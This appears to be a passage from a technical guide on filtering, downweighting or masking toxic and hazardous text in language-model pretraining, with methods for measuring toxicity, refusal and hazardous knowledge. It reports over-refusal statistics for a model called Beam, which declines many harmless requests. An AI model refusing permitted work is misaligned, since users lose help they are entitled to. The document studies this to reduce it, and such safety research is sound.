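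An average over all kinds of hate speech can hide the losses that matter most, so the developer should report results separately for explicit insults, implicit hate and posts written to fool a classifier. The test also needs harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it and posts in which people use slurs about themselves.

### Measuring toxic generation

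*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) defines the three usual measures. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores as toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts.

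Toxicity probability barely changes when a model is already very toxic, so the developer should also report toxic fraction, with separate results for no prompt, harmless prompts and provoking prompts.

Grading a model with the classifier that filtered its training data is circular, because the model can score better just by avoiding words that the classifier wrongly flags. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides a classifier's systematic errors. A sample of human ratings avoids the circularity, but switching from the Perspective API to Detoxify doesn't, because both were trained on Jigsaw's data.

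#### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access to the Perspective API in February 2026 and offers no help with migration before the service closes at the end of December. A developer who starts a comparison now can't count on the API for the final scores.

Perspective API scores from different dates are also not comparable, because the same text can receive a different score later. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored Real Toxicity Prompts, the number of toxic prompts fell by almost half. They also rescored text from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on toxic fraction, although its text had not changed.

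Drift in toxicity scores can be as large as the effect of a treatment. When one detoxification method's outputs were rescored, their expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, a relative drop of 29%. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues lowered toxic generation by 24% by deleting about a seventh of C4.

Rescoring only the continuations creates a subtler error. The old scores also determine which prompts count as toxic, and many of those prompts are harmless by the newer standard, so a model can look better behaved after toxic prompts than it is.

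To avoid these problems, the developer should keep every generated text and score all the arms together with one fixed version of an open classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible and, if a language model judges the texts, disclosing its settings and prompt. They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which a developer can use to see where a new classifier disagrees with Perspective.

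### Measuring refusal and hazardous knowledge

A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so the developer must also report how often the model refuses harmless requests. In its developers' tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, Beam would refuse or redirect about 9 harmful requests and not comply with about 183 harmless ones. The 183 would be lower in practice if the harmless test requests look more suspicious than ordinary ones.

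Tests on small models may overstate over-refusal. Beam learned its safety behaviour partly from a teacher model, and enlarging that teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut wrongful refusals by 48.7%.

All the arms need the same post-training, and the developer should test them after each stage. Li and colleagues' 4chan models were almost equally toxic after supervised fine-tuning but differed greatly in toxicity after preference training, so a developer who tested at only one stage could conclude either that the pretraining data mattered little or that it mattered a lot.

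For hazardous knowledge, the developer should count correct and useful answers, and leave out questions that a model can answer from the wording of the options alone. If the model will be open-weight, the developer should repeat the tests after fine-tuning it, because other people can fine-tune it too.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition falls only on implicit or adversarial hate | The model knows common insults but has lost rarer forms of abuse | Try masking, or a milder threshold |
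| Toxicity falls without a prompt but not after provoking prompts | Weights on whole documents | Act on sentences or tokens |
| Random deletion does as much damage as targeted deletion | Too little text | Add clean text before changing the treatment |
| A loss weight of 0.05 gives the same model as full data | Many passes over the same text, or an error in the code | Check the gradients, then reduce the passes |
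| Refusals rise for harmless requests about rare subjects | The model refuses whatever is unfamiliar | Add harmless examples in post-training |
| The training loss spikes in the weighted arms only | Uneven weights | Examine the batches where the spikes occur |

Weights between 0 and 1 add little noise by themselves, so a loss spike suggests that the program is creating large weights somewhere, for example by dividing by the average weight of a very small batch. One test is to shuffle the weights at random among the sentences and train again. If the spikes remain, they come from the spread of the weights or the code that applies them, and it may help to cap the weights or divide by a corpus-wide average instead. If the spikes disappear, they are related to the text that got the unusual weights.

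### What developers disclose

Longpre and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers often reported which filters they used but rarely explained why. Developers of recent models mostly report deleting harmful text and using graded weights only for quality.

Beam, released in November 2026, used both removal and downweighting. Its developers deleted sexually explicit text, but sorted English web pages into 20 quality tiers and sampled the better tiers more often. They discarded the lowest 11 tiers, or 55% of the web tokens, and repeated the best pages about twice. This graded schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling evenly from the nine tiers they kept. In smaller tests, the best number of tiers to keep rose from three to six as the models grew, so a cutoff that works for a pilot may be too strict for the final model.

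The *Apertus* developers deleted the most toxic 5% of documents in only nine languages. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational pages, which they considered already filtered. They also left about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens out of the loss. They did this to limit memorization, not toxicity, but it shows that loss masking is practical in a very large run.

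OpenAI filtered out certain data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats before training two open-weight models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also sampled several biology datasets about half as often, with no substantial effect on performance in biology.

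Meta, by contrast, did not filter the pretraining data for Llama 2 (2023) for toxicity. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and worried that heavy filtering would accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. It also expected an unfiltered model to need fewer examples in safety tuning. These are still the main arguments for keeping toxic text, though Meta's decision was not a controlled test of them.

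### A moderation model

Suppose a social network wants a model that labels posts as hateful or harmless. The model outputs only a label, so whether it can generate toxic text hardly matters. The developer should choose the arm whose model best detects implicit and adversarial hate, provided it doesn't wrongly flag more posts that use dialect or condemn abuse.

Strict deletion is a bad choice for a model meant to recognize toxic text. On the harder DynaHate test, Longpre and colleagues' strictest C4 filter raised the share of pairs in which a harmless post outranked a hateful one from 15.8% to 24.4%. They advise developers of such models to delete the least toxic documents instead, which gave the best recognition on every test. That advice rests on a single model, so it should be tested in an extra arm of the comparison before anyone relies on it.

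A low weight has little benefit here either, because this model doesn't generate text. Downweighting might make a generative model produce less toxic text while only slightly weakening its ability to recognize such text.

The choice is therefore between full weight and masking. Masking gave better recognition in the SLUNG experiment, but that experiment covered only the last steps of training a small model. The network should keep toxic text at full weight by default and switch to masking if the masked model does at least as well on adversarial posts. If the model will also write to users to explain why it removed their posts, whether it generates toxic text matters again, and masking becomes the better default.

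Whichever treatment it chooses, the network can delete low-quality text, because doing so slightly improved recognition in Longpre and colleagues' tests. It should also collect labelled posts from its own site to teach the model local slang that no web corpus covers well.

### An open-weight model without hazardous knowledge

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's parameters and wants the model to contain as little knowledge as possible about making biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company can monitor and filter a model's inputs and outputs only if it keeps the model private. This company should therefore judge each arm by what the model can do after someone has tried to restore the knowledge.

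Deletion is the right treatment. Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 hazardous documents and the filter catches 98% of them. Deleting those leaves the 200 that the filter missed. Giving them a weight of 0.1 instead leaves the same 200 at full weight and adds the equivalent of 980 more, for a total of 1,180, almost six times as many. The weight would have to be below about 0.002 to add the equivalent of fewer than 20, which is so low that the company might as well delete the text.

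Masking and tags are unsuitable for a similar reason. A model can learn a procedure from the unmasked parts of a protocol. Chen and colleagues point out that training with tags still teaches the model harmful knowledge, which a clever prompt may elicit.

The company should set a low threshold and accept losing some harmless biology text. A word list followed by a classifier would keep the cost down, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment a filter of this kind lowered general-knowledge scores by only about a point. If token-level labels are available, the company can also remove hazardous passages from documents that the filter keeps.

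The pretraining data should keep news reports, histories and arms treaties that mention biological weapons, so that the model can still learn to recognize and decline dangerous requests.

Before release, the company should fine-tune the filtered model on text about the missing subject and record how much text it takes to restore the knowledge. If a small amount is enough, the filter has missed too much, and the company should lower the threshold and train again or keep the parameters private.

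The argument for deleting virology papers doesn't apply to the insults in the same corpus. The company can mask abusive sentences in the same run. Masking is safer than tagging for a model that anyone can download.
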